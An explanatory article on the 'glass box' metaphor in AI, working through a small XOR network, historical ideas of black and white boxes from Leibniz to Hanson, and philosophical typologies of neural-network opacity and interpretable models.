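# The Glass Box Metaphor in AI and the Claim That a System Can Be Understood Without Being Read

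## Seeing, reading and understanding a neural network

In artificial intelligence, a "glass box" is a system whose insides are open to view. The term plays on the older "black box", a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI, partly fit both descriptions. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it, but will learn almost nothing from the printout about what the network does. In *A Beautiful Puzzle*, Lang (2026) interviewed Thomas Fel, a researcher on networks that interpret images, who prefers "glass box" because all the numbers are visible but nobody knows yet what they mean.

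The glass box metaphor comes with a further claim, that people can understand such a system without reading it, through the data it learned from, its design and its purpose. Judging this claim requires distinguishing between seeing the insides of a system, reading them and understanding the system, which people conflate in everyday speech. The three differ even in a network small enough to compute by hand.

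### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many small computing units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a *weight*, adds up the results together with one extra number (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and then a = f(z).

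The result a is the unit's *activation*. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The simplest and perhaps most common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU, this unit's activation is also 0.87.

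Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are numbers inside the network. The weights (which usually include the biases and are also called parameters) stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

People choose a network's *architecture* before training. It specifies how many units there are, how they form layers, and which units feed into which. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. As Trott explains in an introduction to research on the insides of language models, a mechanism called attention updates each word's list with information from the words around it.

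Developers of a neural network choose its architecture, its training data and an *objective*, which is a measure of success, but they don't set its weights by hand. For a language model, the basic objective is to predict the next word of any snippet from the data. The weights start out random. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts them to make the correct answer slightly more likely, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this happens trillions of times. The architecture, data, objective and adjustment rule together make up the training recipe. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that the work resembles gardening, since someone can grow a tomato plant by watering and weeding without knowing how the plant works.

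### A network with two hidden units

The logical function "exclusive or", or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR if it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But (1, 1) must give 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b meet all four conditions.

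Two hidden units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin, following an earlier textbook, use these:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

(They pass the output through one more ReLU, which doesn't change the result for the four inputs of interest.) The full printout of this network is nine numbers: four weights into the hidden units, two biases on those units, two weights from them to the output, and a final bias of 0.

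For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit gives 2, the second gives 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be. For (1, 0) the hidden units give 1 and 0, and the output is 1.

Now change the numbers. Multiply everything that flows into h₁ by 3, and divide the weight that leads out of it by 3. Halve everything that flows into h₂, and double the weight that leads out. The new network is:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂)
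h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5)
output = h₁/3 − 4h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First network: h₁, h₂ | Output | Rescaled network: h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 6, 0.5 | 0 |

Every nonzero number in the printout is now different, and so is every nonzero activation, but the outputs are the same for this input and all others. This is because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying a unit's input by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancel out. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out the general rule, which covers every hidden unit in a ReLU network of any depth. Each such network therefore belongs to an infinite family with different weights and identical behaviour. Reordering the hidden units within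 a layer also leaves the behaviour unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows with a one-line sum. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

So the size of a single weight is a poor guide to how important a unit is. The two hidden units have identical incoming weights in the first network, but in the rescaled one those of h₁ are six times as large as those of h₂. Someone who assumed that larger weights matter more would wrongly conclude that h₁ had become the dominant unit.

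### Access, reading and understanding

*Access* means being able to inspect, record and alter every part of a system. Anyone with pencil and paper has this access to the XOR network, and whoever holds the weights of a large language model has it to that model. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers can read every parameter, record the activation of every component for a given prompt, edit both, and copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. Yet according to the magazine, these numbers do not provide an explanation and help little in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

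*Reading* means saying correctly what the parts of a particular trained network represent and do. One reading of the first XOR network is that h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, h₂ is above zero only when both are, and the output is the count, minus two if both are 1. This is a hypothesis about the network's nine numbers, not something written in them, so it needs a test. If h₂ marks the case where both inputs are 1, forcing it to 0 should leave a network that only counts, and the outputs do become 0, 1, 1 and 2. An engineer can also use the reading to change the network's behaviour. Replacing the −2 with −1 turns "exactly one" into "at least one".

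The same reading fits the rescaled network, provided the reader allows for h₁ rising in steps of three. The philosopher Rémy Demichelis argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) that as calculations proceed through a network, the link between the numbers and things in the world gets diluted, until nobody can know what the number 0.42 at "neuron 456" means. Demichelis concludes that it means nothing. That is right for a number in isolation, since the 0.5 at h₂ in the second network does the same job as the 1 at h₂ in the first. But 0.5 with an outgoing weight of −4 takes 2 off the output, just as 1 with −2 does. The rescaling preserves the relation between a unit's input side and its output side, and a reading has to describe that relation. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that one cannot read a network number by number. Whether one can read it in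 some other way remains open.

Even the label "XOR" depends on information that isn't in the printout. The formula accepts any numbers. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1, and inputs of 3 and 0 give −1. Only someone who knows that the inputs are supposed to be 0 or 1 would describe the network as testing whether exactly one of them is 1.

The small network also makes reading look easier than it is for large models, for two reasons. First, large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, enough, by TechSpot's comparison, to carpet entire cities if someone printed them out. Second, a person chose the small network's nine numbers with a plan in mind, and reading them mostly recovers that plan. Jurafsky and Martin say that they stipulated the weights and that real networks learn theirs. A trained network has no designer who can explain what h₂ is for. Fel compares such a network to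 a program that training has written in "a language we do not yet know how to read". He wants to start from the weights and arrive at a description of the computation that explains why the model predicts what it does and is short enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise. For XOR, "count the ones, and take off two if both are on" is such a description, but nobody has one for a whole large language model.

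*Understanding*, the widest of the three terms, means being able to explain, predict and usefully change what a system does, by any method. Someone who has never seen the nine numbers may still know that a network with two hidden units was trained on the four rows of the XOR table until it got them all right. From that alone, they can predict all four outputs and explain that the network gives 0 for (1, 1) because the training data paired that input with a 0. They can also change the behaviour by altering the last row of the table and training the network again.

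The four rows do not give the output for an input like (0.5, 0.5). Anyone with access to the network can run it and see the output, but that is hardly prediction. A useful prediction has to come before the run or cover many runs together. Reading the network lets one predict many runs together. In the first network, both hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs, so for inputs of zero or more, the output rises to 1 as that sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily.

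Some would reject so wide a definition of understanding. Trott describes an explanatory gap, in which someone knows every detail of a language model's training and the exact value of every weight, but not how these produce specific behaviour. In Trott's view, understanding a model means knowing both how it behaves in different contexts and how its components produce that behaviour. This definition rules out understanding without reading, because it makes reading part of understanding. It may be better for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model behaves well for the reasons its developers hoped, but using it to argue against the claim would be circular. The wider definition makes the question empirical, since the answer depends on how well people can explain, predict and control a network from knowing how it came about.

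### Two kinds of input

"You can understand the system from its inputs" is ambiguous. The inputs may be the training data, which shaped the weights, or the run-time inputs, which the finished network processes. In the XOR case the two look alike, since the same four pairs of numbers can serve as both. In a language model, the training data is an enormous body of text, while the run-time input is the prompt a user has just typed.

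The claim about understanding relies mainly on the training data. Demichelis shows its appeal with the example of an image classifier that mistook snowy landscapes for pictures of wolves, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Someone who knows this has a good explanation of the mistake and a remedy (add wolves on grass and huskies on snow), without having to find where the network represents snow. The run-time input alone, a photograph of a husky in a snowy garden, would not be enough. Still, the explanation is much easier to give once somebody has noticed the mistake. Pictures of wolves also share many other features, such as grey fur and pointed ears, and nobody can tell from the data alone which of these regularities the network learned.

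### What people mean by "glass box"

Four senses of the phrase are in current use:

- In Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI’s Black Box*, a glass box is a system whose algorithms, training data and finished model are all available for anyone to see.
- For Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, it is a system that learns its rules from data but whose rules remain simple enough for experts to inspect, such as a small decision tree.
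- The glass box of Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, goes around the system: a set of explicit norms for what may enter and leave it, which an observer can check without any knowledge of the inside.
- Fel's glass box is a network whose parts are all visible and which nobody can yet read.

These senses of "glass box" conflict. If a developer published a large language model with its weights, code and training data, it would be a glass box in the Scientific American sense and in Fel's, but Rystrøm and colleagues would call it a black box, as they do deep neural networks in general. Aler Tubella and colleagues could build their kind of glass box around the model even if the developer had published nothing. The Scientific American essay itself acknowledges that researchers sometimes call even fully disclosed systems black boxes in some respects. The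 phrase has no single authoritative definition, so readers have to find out which sense a writer means.

Some of the confusion comes from software testing, where a "glass box" or "white box" test is one that uses knowledge of a program's code. *Glass-Box Analysis for Computer Systems* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) extends the idea to computer systems in general. It defines a glass box as a system whose observer can see every component "and therefore can trace cause and effect throughout the system". That inference is often reasonable for code that people wrote to be read. For a neural network, it holds only in the limited sense that an observer can trace the arithmetic. Someone can follow every step from (1, 1) to 6 and 0.5 and then to 0 without knowing that the second hidden unit stands for "both".

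Stated exactly, the glass box claim is that *a person who knows a neural network's training data, architecture and purpose can explain, predict and usefully change its behaviour, even when nobody can say what its internal parts represent or do.* "Purpose" here has to mean the training objective, since a purpose that exists only in a developer's mind has no effect on the weights. Nobody can say what most of the parts inside today's large networks represent or do, and how much will stay unread is in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire that about 70% of the neurons in a sample from one early language model have a single main meaning. It also reports an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that making sense of some of what a neuron does is no guarantee of a complete picture.

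## Black boxes and glass boxes before neural networks, 1714 to the 1990s

The idea that someone could see every part of a system and still not understand it is much older than computers. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz set it out in 1714 in the *Monadology*, a summary of his philosophy in some 90 short paragraphs. In section 17 he asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person can walk into it as into a mill. He says the visitor would find parts that push one another, but nothing that explains a perception.

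### Leibniz's mill

The argument has four steps:

1. Enlarging the machine does not change how it works, so if the small machine perceives, the large one does too.
2. A visitor to the large machine can see every part and every motion.
3. The visitor finds only parts pushing one another.
4. So the mechanism does not explain perception.

Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

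The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, which assumes that if the mechanism did explain perception, a person looking at the parts would notice. The standard reply is that the visitor is inspecting the wrong level. Leibniz had himself designed a calculating machine, and a visitor walking through an enlarged adding machine would see toothed wheels and nothing that looks like arithmetic, even though the machine adds. The position of each wheel stands for a digit, and when a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a catch moves the next wheel on by one. A visitor who examines the wheels one at a time will miss this "carrying the one", because it depends on how several wheels work together and what their positions stand for.

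A defender of Leibniz can answer that perception, unlike adding, is not just a matter of what a machine does. For Leibniz, a perception is a single state that represents many things at once, and he thought that no collection of separate parts could have that kind of unity. Many philosophers today have a similar worry about conscious feeling, and the adding machine example doesn't remove it. But the example does show that failing to find an explanation among the parts is poor evidence that there is none. The visitor to the mill has complete access to the machine but can't read it, like someone holding a printout of a neural network.

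### The black box

The engineers who made the "black box" a technical idea had no access to the inside. In the 1920s, electrical engineers were already describing some circuits purely by the voltages and currents at their terminals. The phrase spread from radar research during the Second World War, when the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) housed its amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. In 1942, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who was working on aiming anti-aircraft guns, wrote of specifying what an instrument does before considering what is in the box.

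After the war Wiener's work grew into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the black box a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a sealed device of alien origin, with switches and buttons on the outside. An experimenter operates them and writes down what follows, such as a change in a sound, a rise in temperature, or a movement of a dial. The experimenter looks for regularities in this record, which Ashby called the *protocol*, and uses them to predict the next response. Because the experimenter chooses the inputs, these regularities can also support conclusions about cause and effect. But Ashby insisted that everything one can learn about a black box comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more".

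This rules out learning how the box is built. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce any given outward behaviour. Ashby was not alarmed by this, because he thought people deal with black boxes all the time. A child learns to open a door by working the handle, without seeing the latch. Even a bicycle is a black box to its rider, who cannot see the forces between its atoms.

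In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener contrasted the black box with a "white box", a system built to a known structural plan, so that the relation between input and output is settled in advance.

### Moore's experiments on machines with memory

Experiments are harder to plan when a box has memory, because the same input can give different outputs at different times. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) what such experiments can establish. (A *Gedankenexperiment* is a thought experiment.) Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each time someone presses a button, the machine displays the output for its current state, then moves to another state or stays where it is, depending on the button.

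Here is a machine with three states and two buttons, x and y:

| Present state | Output | Next state after x | Next state after y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | A |
| B | 0 | C | A |
| C | 1 | A | C |

Suppose an experimenter has this table but doesn't know which state the machine is in. Pressing x once separates C, which gives a 1, from A and B, which give a 0. Pressing x twice separates all three states, because the outputs are 0, 0 from A; 0, 1 from B; and 1, 0 from C. Pressing y first would ruin the experiment, because y leads to A from both A and B, and no further presses can reveal whether the machine started in A or B.

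Moore proved that if any experiment can tell two states of an n-state machine apart, then one with at most n − 1 inputs can. To see why, group the states so that two share a group if no experiment of a given length separates them. Experiments with one input give at least two groups, unless every state has the same output, in which case no experiment separates any states. Allowing one more input either splits a group or leaves the groups unchanged. If they are unchanged, longer experiments won't split them either, because a longer experiment can only separate two states by leading them to states that a shorter one already separates. So the number of groups rises by at least one with each added input until it stops rising for good. There can be at most n groups, so the splitting must stop by n − 1 inputs. In the example, n − 1 is 2, and A and B do need two inputs.

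If one entry in the table is changed so that x leads from B to A instead of to C, every button pressed in A or B leads to A or B, and both give the output 0. A machine that starts in either state will therefore display 0 forever. A and B are now *equivalent*, and no experiment of any length can tell them apart. An experimenter also can't distinguish this machine from one with only two states, in which a single state replaces both A and B. Someone who opened the box might still find three separate arrangements of parts. The two XOR networks are a similar case.

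The experimenter in the example had the table. Without it, no finite experiment is conclusive. After a thousand presses, some other machine would always have given the same thousand outputs but would differ on the next, for instance because it has a counter that changes its behaviour at press 1,001. But a counter needs states, so a limit on the number of states also limits how high it can count. If two machines have at most n states each, they can be treated as a single machine with 2n states, and by Moore's bound any difference between their starting states can be detected within 2n − 1 presses.

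This matters for the claim that people can understand a system without reading it. The number of states in a machine's design limits how long a difference in behaviour can stay hidden, and an experimenter can use that limit without knowing what any state is for. The limit is seldom practical, though. A device with just 30 on-off switches has 2³⁰ possible states, or more than a billion, so the limit would be over two billion presses. The experimenter might also have to try a vast number of different sequences, restarting the machine each time.

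### Boxes that people choose not to open

The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge broadened the idea in *A General Black Box Theory* (1963). He considered the contents of a black box "altogether irrelevant to the approach under consideration", so a box can be black because the investigator ignores its contents, not only because they are inaccessible.

Bunge separated three problems that an investigator may face. In the *prediction problem*, the investigator knows the system's properties and the input, and wants to find the output. In the *inverse prediction problem*, the investigator knows the properties and the output, and wants to find the input. In the *explanation problem*, the investigator has pairs of inputs and outputs, and wants to find what kind of system could have produced them.

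Success at predicting a box's output leaves much of the explanation problem unsolved. A box that adds two numbers must output 5 when given 2 and 3, so the prediction problem has one answer. But infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 5, so the output alone doesn't reveal the inputs. An investigator who has seen the box turn 2 and 2 into 4, and 0 and 0 into 0, can't tell whether it adds or multiplies. Trying 3 and 1 would settle that, but not whether the box adds with wheels, with transistors or by looking up the answer in a table.

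### Hanson and the theory that becomes glass

Scientific theories can be black boxes in this sense too, even though anyone can read their equations. The American philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson described how a theory can pass from black box to grey box to glass box. At first the theory is only a means of calculating, and no one sees why its predictions are correct. It becomes a grey box as scientists begin to make sense of it, and a glass box once they find the phenomena intelligible through it.

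Hanson, in *A Picture Theory of Theory Meaning*, compared a black box theory to a calculating machine that gives the right answers when one puts in the observed values and turns the handle. His example was quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact. Physicists in the 1940s made its calculations manageable with renormalisation, a technique that, in Hanson's account, introduced negative probabilities and other oddities. Defenders of the black box view argued that nature could not resemble such messy mathematics, so the theory's only purpose must be to produce the numbers.

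Newton's mechanics was in effect a black box to Leibniz and a glass box to the mathematician Leonhard Euler. According to Hanson, in *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, Leibniz regarded Newton's theory as a mere algorithm, very effective at producing numbers but lacking the causal explanations he expected from natural philosophy. Euler later held that explaining something in nature meant reducing it to the motions, positions and energies of its smallest constituents, as Newton's mechanics does.

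Newton published the theory in the *Principia* in 1687, so Leibniz had the same access to it as Euler. They differed in whether they saw it as a set of rules for getting numbers or as a pattern that made sense of the world. Hanson illustrates this kind of difference with a simple drawing that looks like a meaningless arrangement of lines until someone says that it is a Mexican on a bicycle, seen from above. The viewer then sees how the same lines belong together.

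One may suspect that this "intelligibility" is just a comfortable feeling that comes with familiarity. Hanson warned against confusing the feeling of comprehension with the structure of an explanation, and his history of flight suggests a way to keep them apart. For a flat plate in a stream of air, Newton's assumptions give the force as

F ∝ ρV²S sin²α,

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed relative to the plate, S the plate's area and α the angle at which the plate meets the stream. At an angle of 5 degrees, sin²α is about 0.0076, so the force is less than 1% of what it would be on a plate facing the stream squarely. By Hanson's reckoning, a Boeing 707 would need about two football fields of wing to take off.

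Practical people worked on flight without a theory to explain it. Nineteenth-century experimenters measured wing shapes in primitive wind tunnels and recorded the results, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903 after much trial and error. Hanson dates the first real understanding of flight to 1908 and credits the engineer Frederick Lanchester. Lanchester proposed that a wing mainly serves to make air circulate around it, much as a spinning cylinder does in a stream. Above the wing, this circulation speeds up the passing air, which lowers the pressure there and produces lift.

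The mathematicians Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski provided a technique for transforming a circle into the cross-section of a wing. Engineers could then calculate a wing's lift from the much simpler flow around a cylinder. Before that, as Hanson explains, they had to measure each new wing shape separately. Calculating the lift of a wing that nobody has built is useful, whether or not it brings a feeling of insight.

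The Wright brothers do not fit a single meaning of "understanding", and Hanson describes them in two ways. In one essay, he maintains that they did not know what flight was. In another, he grants that they understood it, as an old fisherman understands the sea or a midwife childbirth, but could not explain it to others. There he distinguishes intuitive familiarity from a reasoned grasp of what makes a thing work. The Wrights were very good at changing how an aircraft behaved but could hardly explain its behavior. The glass box claim about neural networks covers explanation, prediction and control together, so evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

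A theory can also predict events without explaining them. Hanson used astronomy to make this point against Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held that to explain an event is to show that one could have predicted it from laws and earlier conditions. In the late sixteenth century, Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and Copernicus's Sun-centred one predicted the positions of the planets about equally well. But Ptolemy's system only forecast the movements of lights in the sky, without explaining why they moved as they did, while Copernicus's offered a way to connect those movements with what planets are. Hanson agreed with Hempel and Oppenheim that an explanation must support prediction, but he thought it must also do something more.

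### Glass-box testing

In computing, glass-box testers use a program's code to choose test inputs, whereas black-box testers use a description of what the program should do. Black-box testers may well have the code but not use it, so their box is black by choice, like Bunge's.

Suppose that a bus company wants a program to set fares. Children under 12 should pay 2 dollars, people aged 65 and over should travel free, and everyone else should pay 4 dollars. The programmer makes two mistakes, forgetting the rule for older people and leaving in a line from an earlier trial. The program now works like this:

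- If the age is under 12, charge 2.
- Otherwise, if the age is exactly 40, charge 0.
- Otherwise, charge 4.

A black-box tester tries one age from each group in the company's rules, say 5, 30 and 70. The program charges 2, 4 and 4, and the last result exposes the missing rule. The tester has no reason to try 40, so the stray line goes unnoticed. A glass-box tester chooses ages that make the program follow each of its three branches, say 5, 40 and 30. This exposes the stray line but not the missing rule, which has no branch in the code.

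The glass-box tester still needs the company's rules, because the code alone does not show that a free ride at 40 is wrong. The method also does not require the code to be intelligible. If someone replaced every name in the program with random letters, an automatic tool could still record which branches had run, and the tester could keep choosing inputs until every branch had run.

The glass stands for access in testing and for intelligibility in Hanson's sequence. Newton's *Principia* met the tester's standard for a glass box from the day it was printed, but it met Hanson's only when people had learned to see the world through it.

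### The black box inside the glass box

Teachers of programming needed a glass box that beginners could both see into and understand. Beginners often have little idea of what kind of machine their instructions control. Opening up the computer would not help, because a beginner looking at its circuits, like Leibniz's visitor inside the mill, would see parts at work but no explanation of what the machine does. *The Black Box Inside the Glass Box* (1981), by Benedict du Boulay, Tim O'Shea and John Monk, proposed that teachers instead introduce a *notional machine*, an idealised computer whose properties follow from the programming language. It should have few parts, which interact in ways a beginner can easily grasp, and it should show selected parts and processes in action on the screen, in words or pictures.

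A beginner might see variables as labelled boxes and watch a number move into one of them when an instruction runs. This notional machine is the glass box, and the processor, memory chips and detailed steps of each instruction stay hidden inside it. It is a practical answer to the problem of Leibniz's mill because it lets the visitor in at a level where the parts are meaningful. This is possible because people designed the programming language and know what its parts are for.

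In the 1990s, designers applied similar thinking to software that adjusts itself to its users. In *A Glass Box Approach to Adaptive Hypermedia* (1996), Kristina Höök and colleagues worried that such programs could become unpredictable and hard to control. They wanted users to be able to see how a program adapts and to correct the results. Their help system therefore related its adaptations to concepts users already knew from their work, instead of exposing its internal workings.

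A glass box of this kind is only as reliable as the simplification it displays. A learner who pictures variables as boxes that hold numbers will expect 0.1 + 0.2 to equal 0.3. In many programming languages the computer returns 0.30000000000000004, because it stores these numbers in binary and has to round them. To explain the extra digits, the teacher has to describe this rounding, which is part of the black box inside the glass box.

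## The kinds of opacity, and models built to be readable, 1988 to 2026

A teacher can explain why a computer gets 0.1 + 0.2 slightly wrong because people designed the rounding, but nobody designs the weights of a trained neural network. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert raised this as an objection in 1988, in an epilogue to a new edition of their book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. As the essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* retells it, a network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers with no visible meaning, so training looks like the only way to program it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made much the same point in 2022 with the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers".

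The objection confuses writing the weights with understanding them. Nobody can write a large network's weights by hand, still. But a compiled program is also a mass of numbers, as the essay points out, and engineers can often work out what the program does by using a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like the original source code. The comparison is imperfect because a person wrote the program's source code, whereas a network never had any.

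Readable parts don't guarantee understanding either. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) remarked how little anyone knew about ordinary computers, although these are "lucidly transparent in their principles of operation". Their example was a program that solves linear equations using only addition, multiplication and division. Every computer scientist thought they knew roughly how many multiplications the job needed, but nobody could prove it. In the same year the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that far fewer are enough when there are many equations.

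In a later essay, *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky also complained that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". Networks have since become good at reasoning, but their weights are no easier to read.

### Opacity for whom

Philosophers usually call this problem *opacity*. Paul Humphreys brought the idea into the philosophy of computer simulation in 2004, thinking of cases like climate models, where a computer performs far more steps than anyone could inspect. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes the definition Humphreys gave in 2009. Put simply, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for judging its results. So the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. It can also become clear to the same person over time. The nine numbers of the XOR network are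 opaque to someone seeing them for the first time, but they may no longer be opaque to that person an hour later.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list them as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex for a person to follow. If a judge ordered its owner to publish the formula, the secrecy would end, but a defendant who knows no statistics might still need an expert to explain the score.

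Müller instead sorts cases by who lacks the knowledge. When a bank turns down a credit card application, the opacity is *shallow* if the bank could find out why but doesn't tell the applicant, *standard* if the bank's own experts don't know why, and *deep* if they could not possibly know. Under deep opacity, Müller argues, an analyst can't guarantee that people's data will stay anonymous, because nobody can know everything the system might do with it. It is hard to be sure that opacity is deep, since years of failing to find something out are only weak evidence that nobody ever will.

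### Algorithm, code and run

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three things people can mean when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and do every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the procedure that trains the model. The XOR network is simulatable, and it becomes decomposable once someone has worked out that h₂ marks the case where both inputs are 1. A large language model is neither simulatable nor decomposable, although anyone can look up the kind of rule that adjusts its weights.

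Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that working through a single input reveals little about the whole. Even a huge program may respond to some inputs by printing an error message, and anyone can follow that path. Creel distinguishes three things a person may know about a system:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Climate models often lack it, because programmers join many smaller models together and patch them with fixes that work but have no basis in theory.
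- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon and so corrupt its data, which nobody could discover by studying the algorithm or the code.

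A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. According to Creel, for example, someone who can trace all the arithmetic in a small image classifier still lacks functional transparency.

### Which features of a network make it opaque

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished *how* a network changes in response to data from *what* it has learned, and held that a network can be opaque in both respects. The classifier that confused snow with wolves illustrates the difference. An engineer could have a complete record of how each training picture changed the weights and still not know that the network was responding to snow, while someone without that record could discover the problem by testing a few photographs.

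Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a similar distinction. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. Søgaard then tests which features of neural networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity by taking a model that everybody considers transparent, adding one feature, and seeing whether it becomes opaque.

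One of these transparent models is a small decision tree that sorts red cylinders and blue boxes into one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders into the other. This is XOR with colours and shapes, which is nonlinear yet easy to understand, so nonlinearity alone can't cause opacity. Continuous numbers alone can't cause it either, because people understand small models that work with probabilities. Søgaard compares hidden units to "mass", a convenient name for volume multiplied by density. A small model that uses such a combined quantity is still easy to follow, although many writers blame opacity on hidden units having no assigned meaning.

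The two remaining features each cause one kind of opacity. Size makes a model inference-opaque, because nobody can keep a million nested conditions in mind. Training-opacity comes from learning in small steps whose order matters. Even a two-parameter network may have been trained on millions of examples in a random, unrecorded order, and a different order could have produced different parameter values. Søgaard exempts step-by-step methods that reach the same result in any order.

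The conclusion about size depends on the words "in general" in the definition. A balanced decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each decision has 2²⁰ endpoints, or just over a million. Nobody could grasp the whole tree, but the reason for any single decision is a list of 20 answers. A person who has been refused a loan needs only that list, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats applicants needs a summary of the whole tree. Søgaard describes the search for such a summary as a trade-off, because a shorter description is easier to grasp but leaves more out. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters from a network with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

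Training-opacity seems to be a problem for anyone who, like the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, wants to understand networks through how they come about. But the glass box claim is about behaviour, and two networks trained on the same data in different orders could have different weights and still behave alike.

### What disclosure would change

Suppose the owner of a system publishes its code, weights and training data. The effect depends on what people didn't know before:

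| What people don't know | Example | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that its owner keeps secret | The formula behind COMPAS | They can look it up |
| How to read a technical document | A defendant who receives the formula | They still need an expert or some training |
| What happened in one run | A bit flipped by a cosmic ray | They can find out only if the owner also publishes records of that run |
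| How training produced the weights | The order of the examples | They may be able to repeat the training, if the order is on record, but not explain it |
| What a large network has learned | Snow or wolves | They can now run experiments on the network, but the files don't contain the answer |

### Models simple enough to follow

If size is what makes a model hard to read, one remedy is to use a simpler model, a glass box in the sense of Rystrøm and colleagues. A common example is the *generalised additive model*. It gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

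score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model learns the constant b and the functions from data. The functions can have almost any shape, but each depends on only one input, so a person can plot it as a curve and read off what that input contributes.

An invented model, with b set to −1, estimates the probability of a new arrest from a person's age and number of earlier arrests. The age curve gives 0.8 at age 20 and −0.9 at age 50, and the arrest curve gives −0.6 for no earlier arrests and 0.7 for three. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability.

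| Person | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20, three arrests | −1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Age 20, no arrests | −1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Age 50, three arrests | −1 − 0.9 + 0.7 = −1.2 | 23% |

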